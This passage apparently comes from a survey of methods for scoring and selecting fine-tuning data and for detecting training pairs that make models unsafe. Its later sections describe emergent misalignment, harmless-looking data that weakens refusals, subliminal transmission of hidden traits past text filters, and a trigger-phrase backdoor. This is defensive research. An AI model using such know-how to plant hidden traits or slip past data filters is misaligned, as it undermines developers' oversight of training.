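*OpenDataArena* (2025) covers more than 120 public datasets and over 600 training runs with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. It reports Spearman correlations, which compare rankings, between scores and training results. Scores for the whole pair, such as judges' ratings of correctness and completeness, generally correlated positively with results. Judges' ratings of the instruction alone showed little or negative correlation, such as −0.51 for clarity in maths.

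The strongest predictor was the average length of the responses, which can be measured without a judge. Its correlation was 0.81 in maths and 0.40 overall, but −0.29 in code, where many other scores also changed sign. A score for how likely an instruction is to need several steps of reasoning had a correlation of 0.54 in code and −0.69 in maths.

Length may indicate where the responses came from rather than cause the high scores in maths. The datasets with very long responses tend to be recent collections of step-by-step reasoning written by strong models, such as OpenThoughts3, whose responses average more than 14,000 tokens. Some public datasets also contain questions from the benchmarks used in the project, including Omni-MATH and LiveCodeBench, and this overlap can make a dataset look more valuable than it is.

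The OpenDataArena team also ranked 23 datasets by their results with Qwen2.5 and again with Qwen3. The two rankings correlated at 0.90 in maths, 0.35 in science, 0.28 in code and −0.32 on general tests. With so few datasets, only the maths correlation is clearly different from zero. One dataset of maths solutions ranked first on general tests with Qwen2.5 and twentieth with Qwen3. A pair's merit doesn't change when the developer switches models, so outside maths no merit score could have predicted both rankings well.

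### DataPrep-Bench and distribution matching

In July 2026, Liang and colleagues tested 18 scorers in DataPrep-Bench. For each of six domains, they fine-tuned three models on each of 8 to 14 public datasets. For scorers that rate single pairs, they averaged the scores over each dataset. They calculated the Pearson correlation between the dataset scores and the fine-tuned models' results.

Their own scorer, the Distributional Alignment Score (DAS), measures how closely a dataset matches a reference dataset for the domain. It turns 5,000 samples into embeddings and computes a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

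$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x, x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y, y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x, y)] \qquad k(a, b) = e^{-\lVert a - b \rVert^2 / 2}$$

Here x and x′ are random texts from the candidate dataset, y and y′ are random texts from the reference dataset, and k is a similarity that falls from 1 towards 0 as two embeddings move apart. If both datasets have the same distribution, the three terms cancel and the distance is zero. A candidate dataset containing only copies of one typical text would score badly, because its first term would be 1. DAS is the negative of this distance, so higher is better.

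The table shows the strength of the correlations, averaged over the three models and ignoring the sign.

| Scorer | General | Maths | Science | Medicine | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Reward model | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Deita's quality scorer | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| QuRating, required expertise | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
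| FineWeb-Edu, educational value | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Superfiltering | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Perplexity | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Variety of vocabulary (MTLD) | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.52 |

Liang and colleagues found that the older scorers sometimes favoured worse data, so a large number in this table does not always mean that a scorer is useful for selection. DAS was the only scorer above 0.70 in maths, science and medicine.

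With so few datasets, many of these figures could be due to chance. In a pool of eight datasets, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant, and the project computed more than 300 correlations. The finance and law pools each had only one dataset from the right domain. In the maths pool, three of the ten datasets were about maths, so a scorer could do well just by recognising the subject. The success of DAS is therefore stronger evidence for relevance as a predictor of training value than for merit.

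Neither project included gradient scores. Liang and colleagues left out LESS because it requires a lot of compute and a known target. The second reason is odd, since DAS also requires a dataset that represents the target domain.

Another part of DataPrep-Bench shows that training on plausible-looking data can lower a model's scores. Twelve systems, most of them built on strong language models, wrote question-answer pairs from textbooks and other domain sources. Liang and colleagues added each system's pairs to a general instruction dataset and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the mixture. All twelve maths datasets lowered the model's maths average, which was 11.7 with the general dataset alone. All twelve finance datasets raised the finance average, from 15.1 to between 27 and 37.

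### Ranking pairs and ranking datasets

A score can rank pairs well within a dataset and still rank datasets badly. In an invented example, a developer wants to improve a model's maths and has two pairs from each of two datasets.

| Pair | Judge's score | Training value for maths |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, first | 3 | 4 |
| Maths, second | 2 | 3 |
| Chat, first | 5 | 1 |
| Chat, second | 4 | 0 |

Within each dataset, the pair with the higher score has the higher training value. But the chat dataset has a higher average score than the other dataset (4.5 compared with 2.5) and a lower average training value (0.5 compared with 3.5). A developer who chose between the datasets by average score would pick the wrong one, as would a developer who combined them and kept the two highest-scoring pairs. The *Poolwise* experiments showed that reward models have a similar weakness when comparing pairs with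 different prompts.

Averages also hide repetition. If a dataset contains one excellent pair copied 10,000 times, its average score is excellent.

Conversely, a score that only detected whether a text was about maths would rank these two datasets correctly, but it couldn't tell a good maths answer from a bad one. The correlations from OpenDataArena and DataPrep-Bench can therefore help a developer choose between datasets, but they don't show that filtering pairs within a dataset works.

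### Perplexity under the base model

Simple measures sometimes predict results as well as elaborate ones. One simple measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.5, its perplexity is 2. If it gives every token a probability of 0.1, its perplexity is 10.

Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, fine-tuned 1,070 models from 12 base models and ten datasets, usually using 1,000 pairs from each dataset. For many models and tests, the datasets with the lowest perplexity under the base model brought the largest gains. Perplexity predicted gains better than the average length of the texts or their embedding similarity to the test.

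This seems to conflict with how training works, since training on a response the model already finds likely barely changes the model. Format may explain part of the result. FLAN, a collection of older language tasks with many one-word answers, lowered scores on most tests, while the conversational datasets Alpaca and UltraChat generally raised them. Xia, Yu and colleagues point out that short texts tend to have very high perplexity, so the measure may partly separate datasets of full answers from datasets of labels. If so, it would be less useful for choosing between two full answers.

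The same experiments included LIMA, a set of 1,000 pairs that people had carefully curated for quality and variety. Models trained on it were not much better than models trained on 1,000 random pairs from Alpaca or UltraChat. This is some evidence against the premise that higher-quality pairs are more useful for training, although it comes from only one dataset.

### Response length relative to instruction length

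In October 2026, Necula and colleagues compared four simple measures: total length, the embedding similarity of the instruction and the response, the rarity of the words in the response, and the response ratio (response tokens divided by instruction tokens). For each measure, they trained Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on the low, middle and high thirds of two datasets, with equal numbers of tokens in each third. All 48 training runs used the same random seed.

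The response ratio was the most reliable of the four measures. Models trained on the highest third had the lowest perplexity on held-out pairs. Claude Sonnet 5 also graded the models' answers to 100 questions, but the confidence intervals for the three thirds overlapped heavily.

When the FLAN pairs were sorted by the similarity between instruction and response, the middle third unexpectedly worked best. Nearly half of the pairs with the highest response ratios were in that third. Necula and colleagues removed those pairs, divided the rest into new thirds and trained again, and the middle third lost its advantage. When they instead removed the pairs with high similarity and sorted by response ratio, the results hardly changed. These checks, which took another 24 runs, suggest that response ratio matters more than similarity.

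The models trained on the highest third of FLAN may have done better because they had far more response text to learn from, rather than because each response token taught them more. Models learn mainly from the response tokens, and training sets with equal total tokens don't contain equal numbers of those. In the highest third, the median pair had 44 instruction tokens and 24.5 response tokens, compared with 113.5 and 3 in the other two thirds. Responses therefore made up roughly 36% of a typical pair in the highest third and 3% elsewhere.

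The study compared thirds of each dataset with one another and didn't include a random baseline, but the experiments with OpenHermes and WildChat did. When Xia, Yu and colleagues grouped the pairs by embedding and selected by length within each group, Llama-3 scored 56.2 and 55.5, higher than with any of the random draws. Qwen2 did about as well as with random selection on OpenHermes and slightly worse on WildChat. The length-based and random selections had equal numbers of pairs, so Llama-3's gain may again come from training on more text.

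### How overlap cancels the advantage of better pairs

Choosing the highest-scoring pairs assumes that their values add up. If v is the training value of each pair alone, and every two pairs in a set overlap by an amount c, the value of a set of B pairs is roughly

$$u = Bv - c\,\frac{B(B-1)}{2}$$

The number of overlaps grows with the square of the number of pairs selected, so even small overlaps eventually matter. Suppose the highest-scoring pairs are worth 1 each but resemble one another, so that any two overlap by 0.01. Suppose random pairs are worth only 0.7 each but are more varied, so that any two overlap by 0.002.

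| Budget | Highest-scoring pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 6.9 |
| 50 | 37.8 | 32.6 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 60.1 |

Random selection catches up at 76 pairs, even though its pairs are individually worse. The formula ignores interactions among three or more pairs and fails for very large sets, but it shows why the better method can depend on the budget.

Duplicates are common in pools built from public datasets because developers keep reusing the same sources. The OpenDataArena team traced where popular datasets came from and found that 16 had reused one collection of competition maths problems and 13 had reused GSM8K.

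Narrow coverage can do even more damage. When Xia, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2 on OpenHermes pairs selected by cross-entropy, its GSM8K score fell from 72.4 to 55.0. Training on random draws instead raised it to between 81.7 and 83.5. The model's average on the other tests was about the same with either method, so nearly all the harm was in maths.

They then grouped the pairs by embedding similarity and took the highest-scoring pairs from each group, which raised the GSM8K score to 81.1. Grouping also improved the average score in six of eight cases (LESS, IFD, SelectIT and cross-entropy, each with both models). All eight averages were still below the random average, so grouping mostly made up for losses caused by selecting by score.

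### Pipelines that combine several scores

Deita limits overlap by skipping any pair too similar to one it has already chosen. *Stratified Selective Sampling* (2025) first sorts the pool by task type, which lets the developer control the mixture of subjects. It then uses different quality scorers for different task types, adds a difficulty score, and clusters the embeddings to keep the chosen pairs varied.

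*D3* (2025) makes variety part of the selection rule. It scores each pair for difficulty and uses a language model to assess whether the pair is dependable. It then selects a set that covers the pool well while favouring difficult, dependable pairs. It can repeat these steps with feedback from the model being trained.

Neither pipeline assumes that values add up. A difficulty score alone tends to favour pairs that are hard because they are wrong or garbled, so it also makes sense to combine it with a quality score. But each addition brings more settings to tune, such as the number of clusters and the weight of each score. If a small selection beats the full dataset, that does not prove the pipeline works, because Diddee and Ippolito found that random selections often do too.

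### How training settings can reverse the result

All of these comparisons depend on how the developer trains the models. Moon, Seo and Lim (2025), in *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, compared LIMA with Alpaca-Longest, the 1,000 pairs in Alpaca with the longest responses. They trained Llama-2-7B on each dataset under 16 settings, combining two values each for learning rate, learning-rate schedule, batch size and number of epochs. GPT-4o compared the two models' answers on three sets of questions.

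Alpaca-Longest won on all three sets under five of the settings, and LIMA won on all three under two. Neither dataset won consistently under the other nine. A researcher who used only one setting could therefore have reported either dataset as better.

Many published comparisons also seem to stop training too early. Moon and colleagues list ten papers that trained Llama-2-7B on about 1,000 general-purpose pairs. Seven of them used three epochs, often with 128 pairs per batch, which means only about 24 updates. In their own experiments, models trained for 15 epochs did much better. After so few updates, a dataset may look better because the model picks up its style quickly, even if another dataset would produce a better model with longer training.

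Moon and colleagues recommend finding good settings for each dataset and comparing the best results. When they did this, Alpaca-Longest did slightly better, as the paper that introduced it had also found. In a fair test of selection, settings should be tuned as carefully for the random data as for the selected data, because settings chosen to suit the selected data could create a lead by themselves.

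The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning can also matter. Diddee and Ippolito repeated their experiments with LoRA, hoping to find the best selection method using less compute before full fine-tuning. The IFEval scores from the two kinds of training showed no clear correlation. The LoRA runs also used more epochs, so LoRA itself may not be the only reason.

### Where selection has helped

Selecting by score beats selecting at random most clearly when the target is known. In experiments by Ivison and colleagues, LESS and the embedding method RDS+ both beat random selection on average when they had examples of the task. Nayak and colleagues also found clear gains at small budgets. When LESS was given random pairs as its target, it did worse than all five random draws in three of the four settings above. Diddee and Ippolito suggest that selection is more useful when the developer knows which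 task or test to optimise for.

Small budgets help when the score measures closeness to a target, since larger ones include less relevant pairs and leave more room for overlap. When the score measures quality, larger budgets may work better. Gondara and colleagues found that selecting by judge score clearly beat random selection when they kept half of the candidates, but not when they kept a tenth. This would make sense if judges are better at finding bad answers than at ranking good ones. Discarding the worse half removes most of the bad answers, while choosing the top tenth depends on small differences between good ones. Results with reward models in the CrowdSelect project showed the same pattern.

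A noisy pool should also favour selection, because there are more bad pairs to remove. Deita's quality scorer gained about twice as much over random selection in the poorer of its two pools as in the better one. But SelectIT's ratings fell further behind random selection on WildChat than on OpenHermes with both models, even though Xia, Yu and colleagues describe WildChat as noisier. WildChat and OpenHermes also differ in subject and length, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise. A better experiment would add known shares of bad pairs to a clean pool to find the share at which filtering starts to beat random selection.

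## Finding pairs that teach unwanted behaviour

Developers can also use these scores to find pairs that would make a model toxic, biased or unsafe, and remove them before training. Even a few such pairs can make a model less safe. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) added 66 pairs containing unsafe responses to 10,000 ordinary conversations and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the mixture. In a small test, the model fully complied with 86% of harmful requests, compared with 62% after training on the ordinary conversations alone.

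If the harm is in the text, a judge or reward model has a good chance of catching it. The top reward model did very well on the safety part of RewardBench 2. But judges and reward models score one pair at a time, and neither measures what training on the pair would do to a model.

*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes emergent misalignment, a 2025 finding that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to deceive people and give malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming. A good judge can spot the security holes in the training code, but a judge looking for toxic or deceptive text would find none.

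### Toxicity filtering in DATE-LM

DATE-LM is a benchmark for data attribution methods, which estimate how much each training example influences a model's behaviour. Jiao and colleagues set up the toxicity and bias task separately with three sources of unsafe pairs. Each time, they hid 66 to 97 unsafe pairs among 10,000 benign ones and used 10 to 30 other unsafe pairs as the target set. A good method ranks the hidden pairs first.

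They score the ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that are unsafe, recall is the share of unsafe pairs that the method flags, and the area is the average precision across all levels of recall. A perfect ranking scores 1, while a random one scores about 0.01 because fewer than 1% of the pairs are unsafe.

A harder version of the task adds 66 to 121 pairs in which the response refuses a harmful request. These pairs resemble the unsafe ones, but developers include such refusals to make models safer.

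| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (trained safety classifier) | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 (trained safety classifier) | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.269 | 0.253 |
| Embedding similarity, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.759 | 0.597 |
| LESS, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.695 | 0.481 |
| Embedding similarity, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.627 | 0.372 |

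Embedding similarity with the 8B model was nearly perfect when the data contained no refusals, but when refusals were included, both similarity methods did much worse than the two best classifiers. A refusal shares its subject and much of its wording with a harmful answer to the same request, so a method based on resemblance flags both. These false alarms are harmful because removing the refusals removes the safety training.

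The choice of target examples also matters. When Jiao and colleagues used a small model's own unsafe responses as targets, instead of responses from the dataset, the LESS score on one source fell from 0.724 to 0.006, no better than chance. A developer investigating a misbehaving model would naturally start from the model's own bad answers.

Jiao and colleagues then removed the 30 most suspicious pairs, using the version without refusals, and retrained. Filtering with LESS produced the lowest rate of fully harmful answers in all nine combinations of model and data, although WildGuard had the better average detection score. On one source, the 8B model's rate was 40.7% with no filtering, 27.3% after filtering with WildGuard and 22.7% after filtering with LESS. Its rate was 32.0% when it trained on no unsafe pairs, and removing 30 of 97 shouldn't produce a lower rate than that. The percentages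 are consistent with tests of only 10 to 30 prompts, answered five times each, so some of the differences are probably noise. LESS may still be finding the unsafe pairs that affect the model most.

DATE-LM also includes ordinary data selection. Llama-3.1-8B was trained on 10,000 pairs chosen from 200,000. Its average score on MMLU, GSM8K and BBH was 63.0 when RDS+ chose the pairs, 61.8 with random selection and 61.2 with LESS, which used one checkpoint. In pretraining, every method beat random selection, by at most about one point.

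### Harmless-looking pairs that weaken safety training

Fine-tuning a chat model on ordinary instruction data such as Alpaca can weaken its refusals, even if none of the pairs is harmful. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for the pairs responsible. They selected pairs whose gradients were similar to those of harmful answers to a few requests and dissimilar to those of safe answers to the same requests. The selected pairs contained nothing objectionable, and many were lists or maths questions. Fine-tuning on them weakened refusals far more than fine-tuning on random pairs did.

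The comparison needs both kinds of answer. When He and colleagues compared pairs with only the harmful answers, the pairs ranked safest did at least as much damage as those ranked most harmful.

Reddy and colleagues applied the idea to all 939,343 pairs in a version of the Tülu 3 data. They computed gradients only in the model's last four blocks of layers, so the backward pass could stop early. Processing the whole dataset took about an hour on eight H100 chips, which would cost $19 to $24 to rent. LESS costs several times as much for a pool under a third the size.

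The researchers removed the 20% of pairs whose gradients best matched unsafe responses and trained Qwen, Llama and Olmo models on the rest. An automated attack that searches for text to defeat refusals then succeeded up to 22% less often. This filtering worked better than using an LLM judge or the 2024 method, and the models kept most of their abilities.

But 20% of the dataset is about 188,000 pairs. They included failed attempts to use software tools, arithmetic word problems and plain coding tasks, and most of these pairs are presumably harmless.

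Reddy and colleagues also tested whether gradients link insecure code to the unrelated misbehaviour that training on it causes. They compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure coding examples with those of harmful answers that fine-tuned models had given to questions unrelated to code. In a random pair of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure one scored higher 86.5% of the time with a Mistral model and 60.4% with a Qwen model, compared with 50% for guessing.

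Even at Mistral's accuracy, a filter would produce many false alarms if bad pairs were rare. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 pairs are bad, and the scores of good and bad pairs follow bell curves of equal width. A cut-off that catches half of the bad pairs would also remove about 5,900 good ones. At Qwen's accuracy, it would remove about 35,000 good ones.

### Concept Influence

A few target examples specify a behaviour imprecisely, because their gradients also reflect their subject and wording. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the target's loss with a direction inside the model. Researchers can find a direction v in which a layer's hidden states, a, tend to move when the model is, say, malicious or sycophantic. The inner product v · a then measures how strongly a text expresses that trait.

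The score estimates how much training on pair z would raise this measure on a test text q:

$$I_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta \big(v \cdot a(q)\big)^{\top} H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta \ell(z)$$

This is an influence function with v · a(q) in place of the target's loss, and H is again the Hessian. (The published formula leaves out the minus sign, without which a high score would mean that the pair weakens the trait.)

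Kowal and colleagues also show that two cheaper scores are rough approximations of this one:

$$\text{Projection Difference} = v \cdot \big[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\big] \qquad \text{Vector Filter} = v \cdot a(x, y)$$

Here x is the instruction, y the response in the dataset and y′ the model's own response. Suppose the dataset's response measures 3.0 on the trait and the model's own measures 2.9. The Vector Filter gives the pair a high score of 3.0. The Projection Difference is only 0.1 because the model already answers that way, so it has little to learn from the pair.

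To test the scores, Kowal and colleagues used four datasets known to cause emergent misalignment: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and maths solutions with deliberate errors. Half of the pairs in each dataset were sound. They scored every pair, removed the pairs with the highest scores, retrained the model and had an LLM judge rate how "evil" its answers were on a scale from 0 to 100.

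With Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. Training on only the 10–20% of pairs with the highest scores could produce a more "evil" model than training on the full mixture, so a small part of the data caused much of the harm. The Vector Filter did well when the bad data was close to the trait, as with medical advice, but sometimes failed completely on the maths errors. An ordinary correctness judge could have caught many of those errors without any information about their wider effect. For sycophancy, the Projection Difference worked best on two of the datasets.

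Different scores improve accuracy and speed. Scoring 1,000 pairs took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence and 1,161 with ordinary influence functions, not counting the time to estimate H. The Projection Difference took 142 seconds, and the Vector Filter took 57, which is about 20 times faster than either influence method.

The Vector Filter also did best on a real dataset, the English part of the OpenAssistant conversations. Training Qwen2-7B on all of it raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8. The lower "evil" score may come partly from training on less data, since it generally rose with the amount of data.

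Concept Influence requires a fine-tuned model that already misbehaves, because its test texts are that model's worst answers. A developer can use the Vector Filter before any fine-tuning, because it requires only the base model and a direction.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described a case in which the text contains no visible trace of the unwanted behaviour. They called it subliminal learning, in a paper of the same name. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, explain the procedure:

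1. A system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues thousands of random number sequences.
3. Software discards any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A "student", usually a fresh copy of the same model, trains on the remaining replies without the system prompt.
5. Researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

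Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but less consistently in open-weight ones. Misalignment could pass from teacher to student in the same way.

Filtering the text doesn't stop a teacher model from passing on its preferences. Cloud and colleagues showed that language models couldn't identify the teacher's preferred animal by inspecting the data. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues filtered a teacher's output with keyword rules and GPT-4.1 as a judge, but word lists, reasoning about everyday questions and news summaries still transmitted animal preferences. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher paraphrased ordinary text, and strict checks kept only the faithful paraphrases. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 19.1 percentage points, and by 18.1 when the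 text contradicted that preference. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) reports that human annotators can't identify such signals either.

Pairs that teach unwanted behaviour can contain perfectly good answers. For example, a reply that continues a number sequence in the right format gives a judge no reason to reject it.

### Why the base model matters

Cloud and colleagues proved that a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, provided the two share a base model. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the base model's by a small change δ, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about Jδ. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference,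 its parameters change by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the learning rate. The inner product of that change with δ is

$$\delta \cdot (\eta J^{\top} J \delta) = \eta \, \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. A student built from another base model has a different J, so the guarantee doesn't hold. The argument covers only one small step, and we can't use it to predict whether the trait will appear in the student's answers.

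In practice, the effect often doesn't appear. Nief and colleagues found that it rose and then fell as they increased the LoRA rank, and that it vanished with full fine-tuning. It also depended on context. One Qwen student named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it named them in 50.4% of answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% when tested without a system prompt.

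The effect also occurs without LoRA, so it isn't just a LoRA artefact. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) trained only the embedding matrix, the table that turns tokens into numbers. The effect grew stronger and appeared even in Llama 3 models that had hardly shown it before.

A shared base model isn't always necessary either. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that traits can pass between different models when the teacher answers a broad range of requests. They also tested data that a teacher had selected but not written. A small OLMo model with a sycophantic system prompt scored about 740,000 existing preference pairs, and training on the 25,000 it scored highest made five student models more sycophantic, including four unrelated to the teacher. A model that chooses training data might therefore pass on a trait without writing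 any of the data. The experiment used the teacher's token probabilities as scores and preference training for the students, so it doesn't show that an ordinary LLM judge would have the same effect.

### Looking for an unknown trait

Gradient similarity could in principle detect a subliminal signal, since it compares effects on the parameters. But the developer would have to think to include a question about cats in the target set. Even testing for the teacher's trait may not be enough, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) studies cases where the student picks up a trait other than the teacher's.

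Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, needs no guess about the trait. It searches for the system prompt s that makes the dataset's responses most probable:

$$\min_s \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(y \mid x, s)\right]$$

If a system prompt produced the data, that prompt gives the lowest expected loss on it. SALVE searches for the prompt by adjusting 128 made-up token embeddings with gradient descent, then asking the model to put them into words. It builds the wording sentence by sentence, keeping the versions with the lowest loss. On number sequences from teacher models that each had a preference for one of four animals, 18 of 20 recovered prompts named the right animal. When GPT-5.4-mini proposed prompts after seeing examples and scores, none of the 20 named the right one.

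SALVE works before training. It still identified the animal when unrelated data diluted the sequences, as long as the mixture changed the student's behaviour. It was less reliable when researchers had created the trait by altering the teacher's hidden states instead of its prompt. It also describes a whole dataset and doesn't identify the pairs responsible.

Egan and colleagues start from several datasets written by one teacher. Their method, STIFLE, fine-tunes the same base model on each dataset separately and compares the parameter changes. A trait should appear to about the same extent in all of them, while skills vary with the task. The estimated trait direction is

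$$\hat{u} \propto S^{-1} \bar{\Delta}$$

where Δ̄ is the average change and S is the matrix of variances and covariances across datasets. Suppose four changes have trait and skill components of (0.9, 4), (1.1, 4), (1, 2) and (1, 6). The average is (1, 4), which is mostly skill. The variances are 0.005 and 2, and the covariance is zero, so dividing by the variances gives (200, 2), which is almost entirely trait.

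In tests with Qwen2.5-7B, removing this direction suppressed the animal preference without harming performance on the task. Exaggerating it made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so a developer can identify the trait. But STIFLE repairs the model rather than the dataset. It also always returns a direction, even if there is no trait, and it could miss a trait that appears only under certain conditions.

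Kowal and colleagues tried something similar with a tiny story-writing model trained to give malicious replies after a trigger phrase. They compared the model's internal features before and after training, without using knowledge of the trigger. Using the new features to find the responsible examples gave an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.946.

All these searches need a control, because a change after training isn't proof of a hidden trait. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that training on data from a neutral teacher also shifted some preferences unexpectedly. The paper's remedy, liminal training, suppresses the transfer of hidden traits while keeping much of the improvement on the task.

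### What each method needs and misses

| Method | What it can catch | What it misses | False alarms | What the developer must know first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, reward model or safety classifier | Harm visible in the text | Harm that appears only after training | Few among refusals for the best classifiers | Which kinds of harm to look for |
| Gradient or embedding similarity | Pairs that match known bad examples, including some that look harmless | Behaviour absent from the target set | Refusals, and many ordinary pairs if bad ones are rare | Examples of the behaviour |
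| Concept Influence | Pairs that strengthen a trait, even from a distant subject | Traits without a known direction | Sound pairs that happen to strengthen the direction | The trait's direction, and a model that already shows it |
| Vector Filter | Pairs whose text expresses the trait | Bad pairs on distant subjects, such as maths errors | Pairs like the model's own answers | The trait's direction |
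| SALVE | Traits that a system prompt can describe | Which pairs are responsible | Few on randomly chosen data | Nothing about the trait |
| STIFLE | Traits found in all of a teacher's datasets | Traits that appear only sometimes | Skills that all the datasets share equally | Which datasets the teacher wrote |

A developer can also record which model wrote each pair and test that model for unwanted traits, as *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests. The record would let the developer avoid training a model on the output of an untrusted model with the same base, the case where the evidence for subliminal learning is strongest.
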